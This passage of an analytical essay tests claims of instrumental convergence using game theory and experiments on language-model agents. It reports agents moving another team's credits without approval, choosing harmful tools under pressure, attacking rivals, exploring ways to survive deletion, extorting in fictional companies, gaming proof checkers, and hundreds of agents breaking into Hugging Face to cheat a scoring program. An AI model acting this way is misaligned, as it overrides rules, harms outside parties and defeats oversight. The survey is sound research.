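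| Value of the prize | Hawks | Contests that become fights | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 4% | 0.8 |
| 5 | 50% | 25% | 1.25 |
| 8 | 80% | 64% | 0.8 |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 12 | 100% | 100% | 1 |

This is the clearest case in which higher rewards push a population toward one behavior, but at first they make behavior less uniform. When the prize is worth 2, four in five animals are doves. When it is worth 5, the population is split evenly between hawks and doves. Above 5, the population becomes more uniform again as hawks become the majority.

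All the animals in the game have the same goal. Where hawks and doves coexist, they behave differently despite this, and neither type would gain by switching. So a mixed population isn't evidence that the agents want different things, and the share of hawks doesn't measure breadth. The game is relevant to breadth only if the prize is useful for many final goals, as energy is.

As with the tool, the prize matters only relative to the cost. If both double, from 2 and 10 to 4 and 20, the share of hawks stays at 20%. This could easily happen if animals respond to richer prizes by growing better weapons, which make fights more damaging. The standard game rules that out by fixing the payoffs in advance. *Evolutionarily stable payoff matrix in hawk–dove games* drops this assumption.

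Players' existing wealth can matter too. In *The promotion of cooperation by the poor in dynamic chicken games*, it affects how they fare, and some doves remain even when *V* is at least as large as *C*. Suppose a fight offers even chances of gaining 12 and losing 10, and a player's utility is the logarithm of its wealth. A player with 1,000 is slightly better off fighting than retreating, but a player with 11 is much better off retreating, because a fight would leave it with either 23 or 1.

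The table also shows that the average payoff is no higher when the prize is worth 8 than when it is worth 2. Trimmer, Barrett and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid environmental change in games*, show that when the prize is worth between half the cost of injury and the full cost, raising its value within that range leaves everyone worse off, because the extra fighting outweighs the extra value. This assumes that the animals adjust their behavior to the new prize. Suppose *C* is 2 and the prize rises from 1 to 1.5. If the share of hawks rises from a half to three-quarters, as the formula predicts, the average payoff falls from 0.25 to about 0.19. If nobody notices the change, half are still hawks and the average payoff rises to 0.5. But any single animal would then gain by fighting more, so they can't all hold back.

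### Contests of endurance

Higher prizes can also increase what agents sacrifice without making them behave more alike. *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (Maynard Smith, 1974) analyzes contests in which neither animal gets hurt and the one prepared to wait longer wins. Both animals give up the time they spend waiting, so the loser sacrifices as much as the winner.

No fixed waiting time is stable, because a rare animal that waited slightly longer would beat everyone else. Very long waits are no answer, since they cost more than the prize is worth and an animal that gave up at once would do better. The stable outcome is a spread of waiting times, in which the share of animals prepared to pay more than *x* is

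e^(−*x*/*V*)

On average, an animal is willing to sacrifice the full value of the prize, so doubling the prize doubles both the average sacrifice and the spread around it. Whatever the prize, about 37% of the animals are willing to sacrifice more than it is worth, and about 39% would quit before sacrificing half its value. The animals gain nothing on average, however valuable the prize is, because the two contestants together sacrifice as much as the winner receives.

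Maynard Smith explains that *V* is the difference in value between winning and losing, not the whole value of what the winner gets. For two birds contesting a territory, it is the advantage of that territory over the one the loser will have to settle for. If every territory in the area improves by the same amount, *V* stays the same and the birds have no reason to wait longer.

Animals can avoid most of this waste if they can both see some difference between them, such as who arrived first. Maynard Smith proves that it is then stable for the earlier arrival to be prepared to wait longer than the prize is worth and for the later one to leave immediately. If the prize is bigger, the earlier arrival must be prepared to wait longer, but it never actually has to. The reverse convention, in which the later arrival stays, is just as stable.

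### Bigger payoffs and noisy copying

Multiplying every payoff does matter when agents copy successful behavior imperfectly. Han and colleagues compared their language models with a mathematical model in which agents tend to copy whoever earns more. In a common version of this rule, the probability that an agent copies another is

1/(1 + e^(−βλΔ))

where Δ is how much more the other agent earns before scaling, λ is the scale of the payoffs, and β is how sensitive agents are to payoffs. If β and Δ are both 1, an agent copies the better earner only slightly more than half the time when λ is 0.01, but more than 99.99% of the time when λ is 10.

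Han and colleagues applied this to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with four strategies ranging from unconditional cooperation to unconditional defection. When payoffs were tiny, chance dominated and all four strategies persisted. As payoffs grew, unconditional defectors took over almost completely. In all 80 combinations of the model's other settings that they tried, defectors were more common at the largest payoff scale than at the smallest.

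The payoffs in this model have grown relative to the noise in copying. If β fell as λ rose, the scale would again make no difference. In a model of a very large population without noise, the scale affects only the speed of change. Stronger selection can also maintain a mix of types. In a large population playing the hawk-dove game with *V* at 2 and *C* at 10, it would keep the share of hawks closer to 20%.

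## Experiments and incidents with language-model agents

In the theorems and games so far, researchers wrote down each agent's goal, but language-model agents come without such a description. In these agents, a large language model reads a text description of its situation and picks actions, such as running a command or sending a message. Nobody can determine what the model ultimately values, if anything, by inspecting it. But researchers can put the same model in two settings that differ in one respect and count how often it breaks a rule or takes resources in each. Any difference in behavior must then come from the setting or from chance.

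### Blocking the permitted route

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested ten models on seven computing tasks of the kind a remote office assistant might get. In one task, the agent had to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall. The approved procedure was to scale services down and request an extension, but the agent could also move credits from another team's account without the finance department's approval. Other tasks offered a chance to disable controls that were about to end a training run, or to hide notes for future sessions. The prompts never mentioned these shortcuts. Each task came in eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%.

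| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, approved route open | 4 |
| Same, but someone is watching | 6 |
| Same, but the rule against the shortcut is vague | 14 |
| Same, but success is critical | 4 |
| Same, but success is critical and the framing is existential | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, approved route blocked | 37 |

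(Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues give the counts for the baseline and the blocked route. The others follow from their percentages and their total.)

The agents almost never took a permitted shortcut that didn't help, which suggests that they took the others because those did help. Blocking the approved route had by far the largest effect. In 74 of the 83 cases that a review of the records confirmed as shortcuts toward the task, the agents tried the approved route first. In one version of the budget task where that route was blocked, GLM-5.1 transferred 500 credits from another team and noted that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5, facing the same obstacle, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

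In this experiment, an environment with *fewer* working options produced more of the behavior. Adding options can also reduce it. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models, which had produced 57 of the 86 cases, the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 blocked runs. When they also had an approved way to report the obstacle, the number fell to 4. The new option may have displaced a narrowly described means, as it would if Armstrong's robots could snatch a remote without hurting anyone, or it may have worked mainly as a reminder of the policy, since a simple reminder also reduced the number to 4.

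Even when the approved route was blocked, the models left the shortcut unused in 173 of 210 runs. In some of these runs the model may have refused to break the rule, and in others it may have failed to find a way, since the tasks differed in how much skill the shortcut took. The rates measure how often an agent will break a rule to finish its task. They don't measure breadth. The seven tasks provide a little variety, but three of them account for 73 of the 86 cases.

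### Stakes and pressure

Making success critical changed nothing in this experiment, but this is only weak evidence against the claim that higher rewards strengthen convergence. When the approved route was open, the agents completed 98.9% of their tasks, so a shortcut could raise their chance of success by only about one percentage point. That gives an agent little reason to take the shortcut, even if success becomes far more valuable. Higher stakes should matter most when the approved route is blocked, and none of the eight versions combined high stakes with a blocked route.

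*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) came closer to that combination. In each of 979 scenarios, the researchers gave a model a task and two tools, and told it that either tool would achieve the objective. One tool was safe, and the other was harmful, with a description that warned of the consequences. Whenever the model used the safe tool correctly, it got an error message. The researchers then raised the pressure in steps along six dimensions, including deadlines, money, scarce resources, threats to the model itself and the prospect of more power.

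All six kinds of pressure made models choose the harmful tool more often. The effect grew as the pressure intensified, at different rates in different models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score under pressure reached 79.0%. The two studies fit the theory that incentives have little effect unless the safe route fails, but they differ in too many other ways to establish it. PropensityBench used simulated dangerous tools and older models, while *Instrumental Choices* used ordinary office work. A better test would use one set of tasks and vary both the stakes and whether the safe route is available.

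Some of the pressures also aren't rewards. A deadline makes delay worse, and a threat makes carrying on as before less valuable, so an increase under "pressure" could come from either side of the trade-off.

Comparing rates across benchmarks can't fill this gap. *SysAdmin* (2026) found power-seeking in 1.82% of system administration tasks, and human checkers rejected 11 of 51 cases that an automated judge had flagged. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, 2025) tested 12 models in 40 scenarios where performance targets conflicted with ethical, legal or safety rules. Violation rates ranged from 0.0% to 62.8%, and most models had rates of at least 25%. The benchmarks use different tasks, models, prompts and definitions of misbehavior, any of which could explain why their rates differ.

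### Scarcity

Several experiments have made resources scarcer. The best known is *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025), which adapts Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which simple agents gather food on a grid. Its language-model agents lose energy at every step and die when it runs out. They can gather more, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt describes these rules but gives the agents no goal.

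In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no other energy anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. These percentages are consistent with six trials per model, so GPT-4o probably attacked in five.

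In a richer world, some of the same models shared energy often and attacked only occasionally. But that world also held up to 60 agents on a large grid and ran for 1,000 steps, so the comparison can't separate the effect of scarcity from the effects of the number of agents, the distances between them and the length of the game. In the scarcer world, an attacker also had little to gain. Standing still cost one unit of energy per step, so taking the other agent's energy could postpone the attacker's death by about 20 steps at most, and the attacker had no task to complete in that time.

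Masumori and Ikegami also tested whether agents would abandon a task to survive. They told each agent to fetch a treasure to the north within 20 steps. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models followed the instruction in every trial. When the path crossed a lethal poison zone, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied a third of the time, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always did.

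The researchers interpret the refusals as a survival instinct that overrides the task. If so, the refusals are weak evidence of *instrumental* convergence. An agent that cared only about the treasure would gain nothing by staying alive without it, so it would enter the poison zone if it had any chance of reaching the treasure before dying. The three models that kept going acted more like the agents the theory describes than the models that turned back did.

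*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) varied scarcity more cleanly. It placed sixteen agents, all running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a small grid. The food supply stayed the same, but the amount each agent had to eat per turn ranged from 2 to 7 units.

| Food needed per turn | Trades | Attacks | Turns played | Attacks per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (first run) | 11 | 76 | 60 | 1.27 |
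| 2 (second run) | 12 | 85 | 60 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 12 | 63 | 60 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 29 | 61 | 60 | 1.02 |
| 6 | 16 | 39 | 58 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 8 | 19 | 20 | 0.95 |

Pasichnyk emphasizes that trade peaked at a medium level of pressure. The attacks matter more to whether agents converge on seizing resources, and scarcity didn't increase them. Their number fell mostly because agents starved before they could fight. Attacks also made up a smaller share of actions, about 12% or 13% when food was easiest to get and 9% when it was hardest. In the apple-gathering game, by contrast, scarcity led agents to fire more often. But Pasichnyk used an old model and ran only one game for each setting except the easiest.

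*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and Prandi, 2026) reports a stronger result. Four agents drew electricity from a shared reserve that refilled over time. In each run, all four came from the same model family (GPT, Gemini or Grok). The researchers held the agents' demand fixed and slowed the refill rate. All three model families preserved the reserve when it could refill fast enough to meet demand, but took more than it could replace when it couldn't. The difference was statistically clear in all nine comparisons.

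Scarcity affected extent here, and in the same direction for models from three companies. But the prompt told every agent to maximize its own continued operation, so the experiment can't show whether agents with other goals would come to pursue survival. The agents also harmed their own prospects by draining a reserve they would need in later rounds. A single far-sighted agent in charge of the reserve would not have drained it, although each of the four may have had reason to fear that the others would take whatever it left.

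Scarcity doesn't always have a visible effect. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents in a sustainability game announced their next moves and could then do something else. Their announcements proved false 44% of the time when they had no permission to lie, and 65% of the time when they did. The pattern was consistent whether the shared environment started with 6,000, 8,000 or 10,000 units of resources. (An agent that simply changed its mind would also count as a liar under this measure.)

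### Rivals, partners and cheats

Experimenters have mostly studied competition by changing the agents' instructions instead of adding rivals. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), models debated under either an ordinary prompt or one that set them against each other. The models only occasionally exaggerated their own merits under the ordinary prompt, but they did so more under the competitive one and also became inflammatory and aggressive. This aggression may not be evidence of instrumental convergence, because insulting an opponent isn't obviously a means to anything.

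*The Energy Society* varied the agents' final goal. Five small models used energy with every word they generated, earned it back by answering questions, and shut down if they ran out. The prompt told each agent to maximize its own energy in one condition and the group's total in the other. Agents working for the group donated energy to restart others, sometimes shutting down themselves as a result. This is consistent with treating their own survival as a means, because an agent that values the group's energy has less reason to stay on when another can make better use of its share. This interpretation is tentative because the prompts in both conditions also named survival as the agents' primary motivation. When the experimenters added a way to sabotage rivals that required little energy, agents rarely used it.

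The startup Emergence has run larger simulations on Emergence World, a platform that Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) built to follow agents for weeks instead of minutes. The first results varied greatly between models. Angelo (2026) reports in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* that the agents running Grok committed 180 crimes and died out within four days. This compares models in one environment, so it is less relevant here than the company's claim, reported by Verdict, that Claude agents kept the rules in a world of their own but committed theft and intimidation in a world they shared with other models. If that result holds up in repeated runs, it would show that the presence of other models made Claude behave worse, but not whether the agents were competing, defending themselves or copying what they saw.

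Emergence World 2, which the company released in September 2026, ran seven identical worlds for 16 days, each with different models. In *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, Barkley (2026) reports that the company introduced shocks such as phishing attacks and misinformation. The agents then concealed some of their activities, and when they believed that people might end the experiment, they explored ways to survive deletion, which is a modest degree of self-preservation. The simulation had no matching worlds without shocks, so it can't show how much the shocks contributed, and the evidence is the company's account of its own product.

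The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a group of agents at Google DeepMind that were trying to prove mathematical statements. Some of them began claiming problems with worthless proofs that the system accepted. After losing problem after problem to them, several honest agents started cheating too. But one agent filed bug reports, demanded disqualifications and stopped work until the organizers restored fair rules, and another exposed the cheating on the public message board. Competition gave all of these agents the same reason to cheat, but they didn't all converge on cheating.

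### Training changes the agent

Some well-known studies change the model instead of its environment. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to sell products, win votes or attract attention on social media. A model wrote two competing messages, a simulated audience chose between them, and training made the model more likely to write like the winner. In most cases, the trained models won more often and also misled more often. Undesirable content increased in nine of ten combinations of model and measure.

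The percentage increases are large partly because the starting points are small. For Qwen, disinformation in social media posts rose by 188.6%, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. Llama was the exception, as its share fell from 7.78% to 5.53% under the same method. In sales, Llama's rate of misrepresentation rose from 2.28% to 2.60%.

These results show what can happen when developers reward a model for winning. But El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, not with models trained to please the same audience without a rival. Models trained without a rival might also learn to exaggerate. The study also uses only one goal per market, so it measures how far training pushes a model toward deception, not how many goals would lead to deception.

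The same caution applies to *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), which compared training methods to test whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Even a clear answer wouldn't show whether a given model behaves differently in a richer or more competitive environment.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, show that such a comparison depends heavily on when in training it is made. They gave the same 76 tasks to 16 successive versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, and a second model judged whether each answer showed reasoning such as evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behavior. The share of answers that did was 25.0% after the model had learned to imitate sample answers and 38.2% after training on preferences between pairs of answers. During reinforcement learning on problems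 with checkable solutions, it rose to 46.1% and then fell to 11.8%.

During reinforcement learning, instrumental reasoning rose to nearly double its initial level, then fell to half that initial level in the finished model. The peak figure is the least certain, because two automated judges agreed on only 55% of the answers there. If two environments are tested with different versions of the same model, the results may differ only because of the training between those versions.

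### Role-play, unclear instructions and imitation

Even if a study holds the model fixed and finds a real change in behavior, the agent may be playing a role, misreading its instructions or imitating what people in stories do, rather than having worked out that power or survival would serve its goal.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* experiments of 2025 placed models in fictional companies and varied whether they faced replacement and whether their goals conflicted with the company's. Some models resorted to extortion or leaked information. The threat of replacement was the right kind of thing to vary because it is a feature of the setting. The main worry is role-play, since a model in an obviously dramatic scenario may be playing a part in a story. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues point out that models behaved differently depending on whether they thought the situation was a test.

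A small change in wording can have the same kind of effect. When Masumori and Ikegami added one sentence telling the agents that they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83.3% to 16.7%. They suggest that its original attacks may reflect a genuine survival instinct. The drop is equally good evidence that the model responds to the type of story it seems to be in, because the rules, the energy and the consequences of dying were the same in both versions. With six trials in each condition, chance would produce a gap this large about 8% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of its trials with or without the extra sentence.

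In PropensityBench, which has a larger sample, OpenAI's o4-mini chose harmful tools 15.8% of the time when their names sounded harmful and 59.3% when their names were bland, though the tools' functions and warnings were the same. The names would not have affected an agent that chose by comparing consequences.

Unclear instructions explain some apparent resistance to shutdown. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite tests in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism while solving simple math problems, and a later analysis that attributed much of this to ambiguity about which instruction took priority. Their own results support this explanation, since merely making the rule vague raised the number of shortcuts from 4 to 14. Running low on resources might also make an agent careless rather than cunning, which could explain the misleading messages from agents low on stock in *Emergent Misaligned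 Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*. The researchers couldn't determine whether those agents were trying to obtain supplies or had just stopped checking their facts.

Masumori and Ikegami attribute what they saw to imitation. People often write about struggling to survive, so a model that learns to predict human writing picks up the same patterns. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) links models' risky behavior under threat to a self-preservation trait that researchers can detect inside the model. This also fits a learned character better than a fresh calculation each time about whether to protect itself.

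An imitated attack does as much damage as a calculated one, but the two explanations predict different trends across environments. An agent that calculates should stop attacking when it no longer gains from it, while an agent that imitates might fight whenever a situation resembles a famine or a war, even if sharing would serve it better. The best evidence for calculation is still the contrast between useful and useless shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices*, 17 against 1. This contrast rules out a general tendency to break rules, but not a habit, learned in training, of finishing tasks by any available means. Models explicitly suspected a test in only 11 of 1,680 records there, though a model may suspect one without writing it down.

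### Many agents, few goals

Whatever the cause of the behavior, breadth is a share of final goals, and these experiments hardly vary the goal.

| Study | What changed | Goal the agents received | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | Options, stakes, rules | Seven office tasks | Cost borne |
| Sehwag and colleagues | Rewards and threats | Many tasks, with a similar choice in each | Cost borne |
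| Masumori and Ikegami | Scarcity, danger, framing | None, or fetching a treasure | Extent and cost borne |
| Pasichnyk | Scarcity | None | Extent |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Scarcity | Staying in operation | Extent |
| *The Energy Society* | The goal, scarcity, sabotage | Own energy or the group's | Cost borne |
| El and Zou | Training | Winning over an audience | Extent |

To measure breadth, an experimenter would give copies of one model many unrelated goals, put every copy in a poor environment and then a rich one, and count how many pursued the same means in each. The experiment could use current agents, and its results would be easiest to interpret if the prompts didn't mention survival, energy or competition.

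In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack. METR judged that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's scoring program worked. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds that they spent days trying to get that program to accept cheated results.

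Knowing how one is graded would help with almost any graded task, so it is a reasonable candidate for a convergent instrumental goal. But the agents were working on the same kind of task and sharing their plans, so 700 of them pursuing the same means is closer to one observation than to 700. It also doesn't show what agents with other goals would have done. About 500 agents took no part, and a LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* quotes one that declined because it considered the activity malicious. The evidence about motives is also imperfect, because 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined were spoofed, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

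The incident is much more informative about extent. Hundreds of agents attacked an outside company, even though their assignment was narrow and temporary and the company's systems were useful to them only as a source of information about their own scores. A goal about as modest as that of Bostrom's 32-paperclip agent led real systems to seriously harm people who had nothing to do with the test.

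## What results about simple models can support

Armstrong compared two situations in one invented grid and drew a conclusion about environments in general. People can draw three kinds of conclusion from a model like his, and each needs different evidence:

- *Possibility*: a behavior can arise.
- *Mechanism*: a particular feature of the environment or the agent produces the behavior.
- *Trend*: the behavior becomes stronger across environments in general as some feature of them increases.

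One clear case is enough to show that agents can come into conflict even when they share a goal. BA has the same goal as its overseers and still has a reason to kill them when they are erratic.

To establish a mechanism, a researcher has to change only the suspected feature and find that the behavior comes and goes with it. Removing the remotes from Armstrong's grid does this, since no robot then has a reason to attack. With real systems, the researcher also has to rule out other causes of the same behavior. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, argues that language models can pick up a tendency to seek power from their training or from the character they have learned to play, without judging that power would help them. Such a model might be good at hacking but bad at telling whether a hack serves a larger plan, so it could carry out dangerous steps in a plan with no plausible chance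 of success. To distinguish this tendency from instrumental reasoning, an experiment needs some settings where the behavior doesn't help the model reach its goal, like the useless shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices*.

Showing a trend requires samples of goals and environments, and a variable tested at several levels. With only two levels, a researcher can't tell a steady rise from a rise followed by a fall. In the earlier apple calculation, the gain from attacking rose and then fell as apples became scarcer, so comparing only two levels of scarcity could have shown a rise or a fall, depending on which two were chosen.

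### Which environments count

Gallow knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to all the decisions Sia might face, because he sees no natural set of quantities that would describe them all. Some of his results hold in every decision, so they don't need such probabilities. The others depend on the decision, and he accepts that interpreting them requires further assumptions about which decisions a superintelligence is likely to face.

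What a typical environment is like depends on how we sample environments. Suppose each environment has between 1 and 10 switches, and every combination of settings is a different outcome, so there are between 2 and 1,024 outcomes. If we pick the number of switches at random, with each number equally likely, half of the environments have 32 outcomes or fewer. If we instead pick the number of outcomes at random from 2 to 1,024, again with each number equally likely, only about 3% do.

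They can also disagree about trends. Take the agent with two doors, and put three outcomes behind the first door and one behind the second, so that 75% of random goals favor the first. Now add 96 outcomes. The result depends on the rule that decides where they go:

| Rule for placing each new outcome | Average share of goals favoring the first door, with 100 outcomes |
|---|---|
| Behind the first door nine times out of ten | 89% |
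| Behind either door with equal probability | 51% |
| Behind the same door as an existing outcome picked at random | 75% |

The last rule might suit inventions that build on earlier inventions. The average under that rule never changes, but individual environments vary a lot. In about 12% of the environments with 100 outcomes, most goals favor the *second* door.

The word "richer" doesn't specify which rule to use. We wouldn't need a rule if every way of enriching an environment strengthened convergence, but in the earlier examples new options sometimes weaken it or leave it unchanged. The claim therefore has to be about a stated population of environments, such as the tasks that companies give to office agents in a particular year, or the grids that a published program generates. Armstrong doesn't name a population, so no set of experiments could confirm his conclusion as worded.

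### Could the agent have had other goals?

Researchers can draw goals at random, but real agents may get theirs very differently. Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Counting rearrangements is therefore evidence about an agent's behavior only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of the rearranged sets of values instead.

He illustrates this with his own values. He rates helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If he swapped the two numbers he would be a robber, but he doesn't believe that other parents or another upbringing could easily have given him those values. He then adds blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. A crime comes out on top in half of the possible ways to assign the numbers when there are two options, and in 18 out of 24 when there are four. But adding crimes to the list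 hardly changes the chance that he would have turned out a criminal.

In Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, the guaranteed share of goals rises in richer environments because more options allow more rearrangements. If training makes nearly all of those rearrangements improbable, their number can grow enormously while the agent's behavior barely changes. Suppose training gives an agent the intended goal, which includes accepting shutdown, 98% of the time, and a random goal the other 2%. If there is one outcome after shutdown and one after staying active, the chance that the agent avoids shutdown is 1%. With 99 outcomes after staying active, it is 1.98%. The added options nearly double the risk but can never raise it above 2%, so the reliability of training matters much more than the number of options.

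In his earlier paper, Thorstad complains that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems. He argues that they show, at most, that designers should use some judgment. That criticism is fair, but Thorstad's own optimism needs evidence too. He expects a superintelligent agent to learn enough morality from imperfect training that it would rather shut itself down than disempower humanity. He also reports that when he told GPT-4o to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to consider giving everyone tumors to speed up the research. A model's answer to a question like this is weak evidence of what an agent will do partway through a long task. In *Instrumental Choices*, agents sometimes broke an explicit rule once the approved route was blocked.

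### Goals that fit the training

Turner and colleagues studied optimal policies and left learned ones for future work. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) take up learned policies in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They ask which goals an agent could have learned, given how it behaved in training, and call these the training-compatible goal set. The set contains every reward function for which the agent's actions in training were the best available.

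In the video game CoinRun, an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. The coin is always at the end of the level in training, so the agent's behavior there fits two possible goals, getting the coin and reaching the end. When experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agent ran to the end instead of to the coin.

Krakovna and Kramar then place a trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. They list six simplifying assumptions:

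- The agent learns a goal during training.
- That goal is a random draw from the training-compatible set, with every member equally likely.
- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- Rewards are never negative. (An agent that expected nothing but penalties might welcome shutdown.)
- The agent gives enough weight to later rewards.
- From the new situation, the agent can't get back to any state it visited in training.

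Their proof swaps two rewards. Suppose that shutdown is the best choice for some goal. The agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but it could collect the reward of a place it can revisit many times. If shutdown is still better, its reward must be the higher of the two. Now exchange them. The higher reward belongs to the place the agent can revisit, so the agent does better by carrying on. Neither state came up in training, so the altered goal fits the training as well as the original did. If there are *n* such places, each provides a different swap, and at least

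*n*/(*n* + 1)

of the training-compatible goals favor avoiding shutdown.

A place counts toward *n* only if the agent's discounted visits to it add up to more than one. For a place *d* steps away where the agent can stay, they add up to γᵈ⁻¹/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9, this is above one for places up to 22 steps away, and with γ at 0.99, for places up to 459 steps away. The guaranteed minimum share therefore rises when more such places are within reach or the agent is more patient, but the actual share does not have to rise.

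The result is a weaker answer to Thorstad than it appears. It concerns only goals that training allows, but the last assumption on the list is that the agent can't return to any state it saw in training. Training therefore hasn't limited how the agent values the states it can still reach, and its goal over those states is as random as in the original theorems. The proof also requires that the shutdown state never came up in training, so it doesn't cover an agent whose developers trained it to accept being switched off.

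### Turner's second thoughts

In his dissertation, Turner predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. He later sharply criticized applying his theorems to trained systems, because rewards in training don't necessarily become an agent's goals. He has said he regrets spending thousands of hours on the power-seeking work and sometimes imagines retracting one or both papers.

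Turner's case against Krakovna and Kramar rests on an experiment with a simulated mouse. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner of a maze. In new mazes, the trained network tended to head for that corner, and it searched for cheese more strongly once there. Turner had predicted something like this from what training had rewarded. A goal picked uniformly at random from all those compatible with training would almost never produce this behavior, because most such goals assign value to arbitrary places in the new mazes, such as the bottom-left square.

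Krakovna agreed that the random draw was a strong assumption, and said that the result was meant for standard reinforcement learning, not language models. She replied that the result only needs to predict whether an agent tends to seek power in a new situation, not everything it does there, and that the motivations Turner described would probably make power useful too. Her reply is plausible for the mouse, which can't reach any cheese after being switched off. But it relies on the informal argument that survival helps with many goals, and the figure of *n*/(*n* + 1) no longer applies.

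Training might also produce goals that favor power more often than random goals do. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that an agent with undesirable goals would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalize misbehavior, so it would earn high rewards and training would reinforce those goals. Turner's dissertation includes a scenario in which agents come to value survival and resources for their own sake because these helped them complete their training tasks. Those agents would all seek survival, but as a final goal rather than as a means to other goals. The share of random goals that favor power is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of trained agents whose goals favor it.

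### Could the thesis turn out false?

In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) raises the more basic objection that the thesis is too vague to test. Arepo argues that people have used the term so loosely that it may never have yielded a meaningful prediction, and suspects that nobody can repair the definition. Even on the best interpretation Arepo can find, the thesis is much worse than a high-level model of AI behavior should be. Yet predictions of an AI takeover rely heavily on it, according to Arepo, who also criticizes how people have applied it to the Hugging Face attack.

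The complaint that the thesis is vague is partly right. If 40% of random goals favor one act out of four, the thesis succeeds by Gallow's standard and fails by Arbital's, which requires 90%. And when an agent ignores something useful, a defender can always say that getting it wasn't worth the trouble. The agents that broke into Hugging Face to learn how their test was graded seem to confirm the thesis. But if they had stayed inside the test, a defender could have said that the risk of getting caught outweighed the benefit, so the thesis gave no reason to expect either outcome.

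Vague usage doesn't make the thesis incoherent. Once a researcher has fixed the goals, the environment, the effort or resources each means requires, and the share that counts as "most", the thesis can turn out to be false. For example, if an experimenter gave copies of a capable agent 1,000 unrelated goals and the copies chose evenly among all the available means, the thesis would be false in that environment. Arbital describes finding a huge machine strung with superconducting cables and concluding that advanced aliens built it, without knowing its purpose. That inference works only if many different goals would lead capable builders to the same few designs.

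Arepo also argues that the thesis is a sweeping prediction made before there was any evidence, and that such predictions have rarely come true. Their success rate depends on which predictions are counted, so this argument has its own sampling problem. The objection about vagueness applies more strongly to Armstrong's trend, because "richer" and "more competitive" need defining too.

### What simple models are good for

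Defenders of these models can point out that other sciences use equally unrealistic ones. The law that all objects fall at the same rate ignores air resistance. Physicists keep the law even though feathers fall slowly, and calculate how much difference the air makes. Similarly, the two-door model isolates one reason why agents with different goals might act alike, and shows how large the effect would be if nothing else mattered.

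This is a good defense of using the models to study mechanisms, but the details missing from models of convergence are often important. For example, adding a permanent log of button presses to the picture-making machine removed the effect completely.

Understanding a mechanism well also doesn't establish whether there is a trend. Pharmacologists may know exactly how a drug lowers blood pressure, but they can't infer from this whether people in richer countries have lower blood pressure. That also depends on diet, age and exercise, and on which countries they compare, so someone has to measure it.

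### A test of the trend

A grid world would be a good place to start measuring, because a computer can generate thousands of grids and work out what agents with different goals would do in each. Suppose that every grid contains one power station. Whoever holds it can move twice as fast, and can stop other agents from moving by cutting off their power. The experimenter then varies three things separately:

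- the number of other tools in the grid: 0, 2, 4, 8 or 16;
- the number of rivals: 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8;
- the value of an agent's best outcome, relative to a fixed cost of taking the station: 1, 3, 10, 30 or 100.

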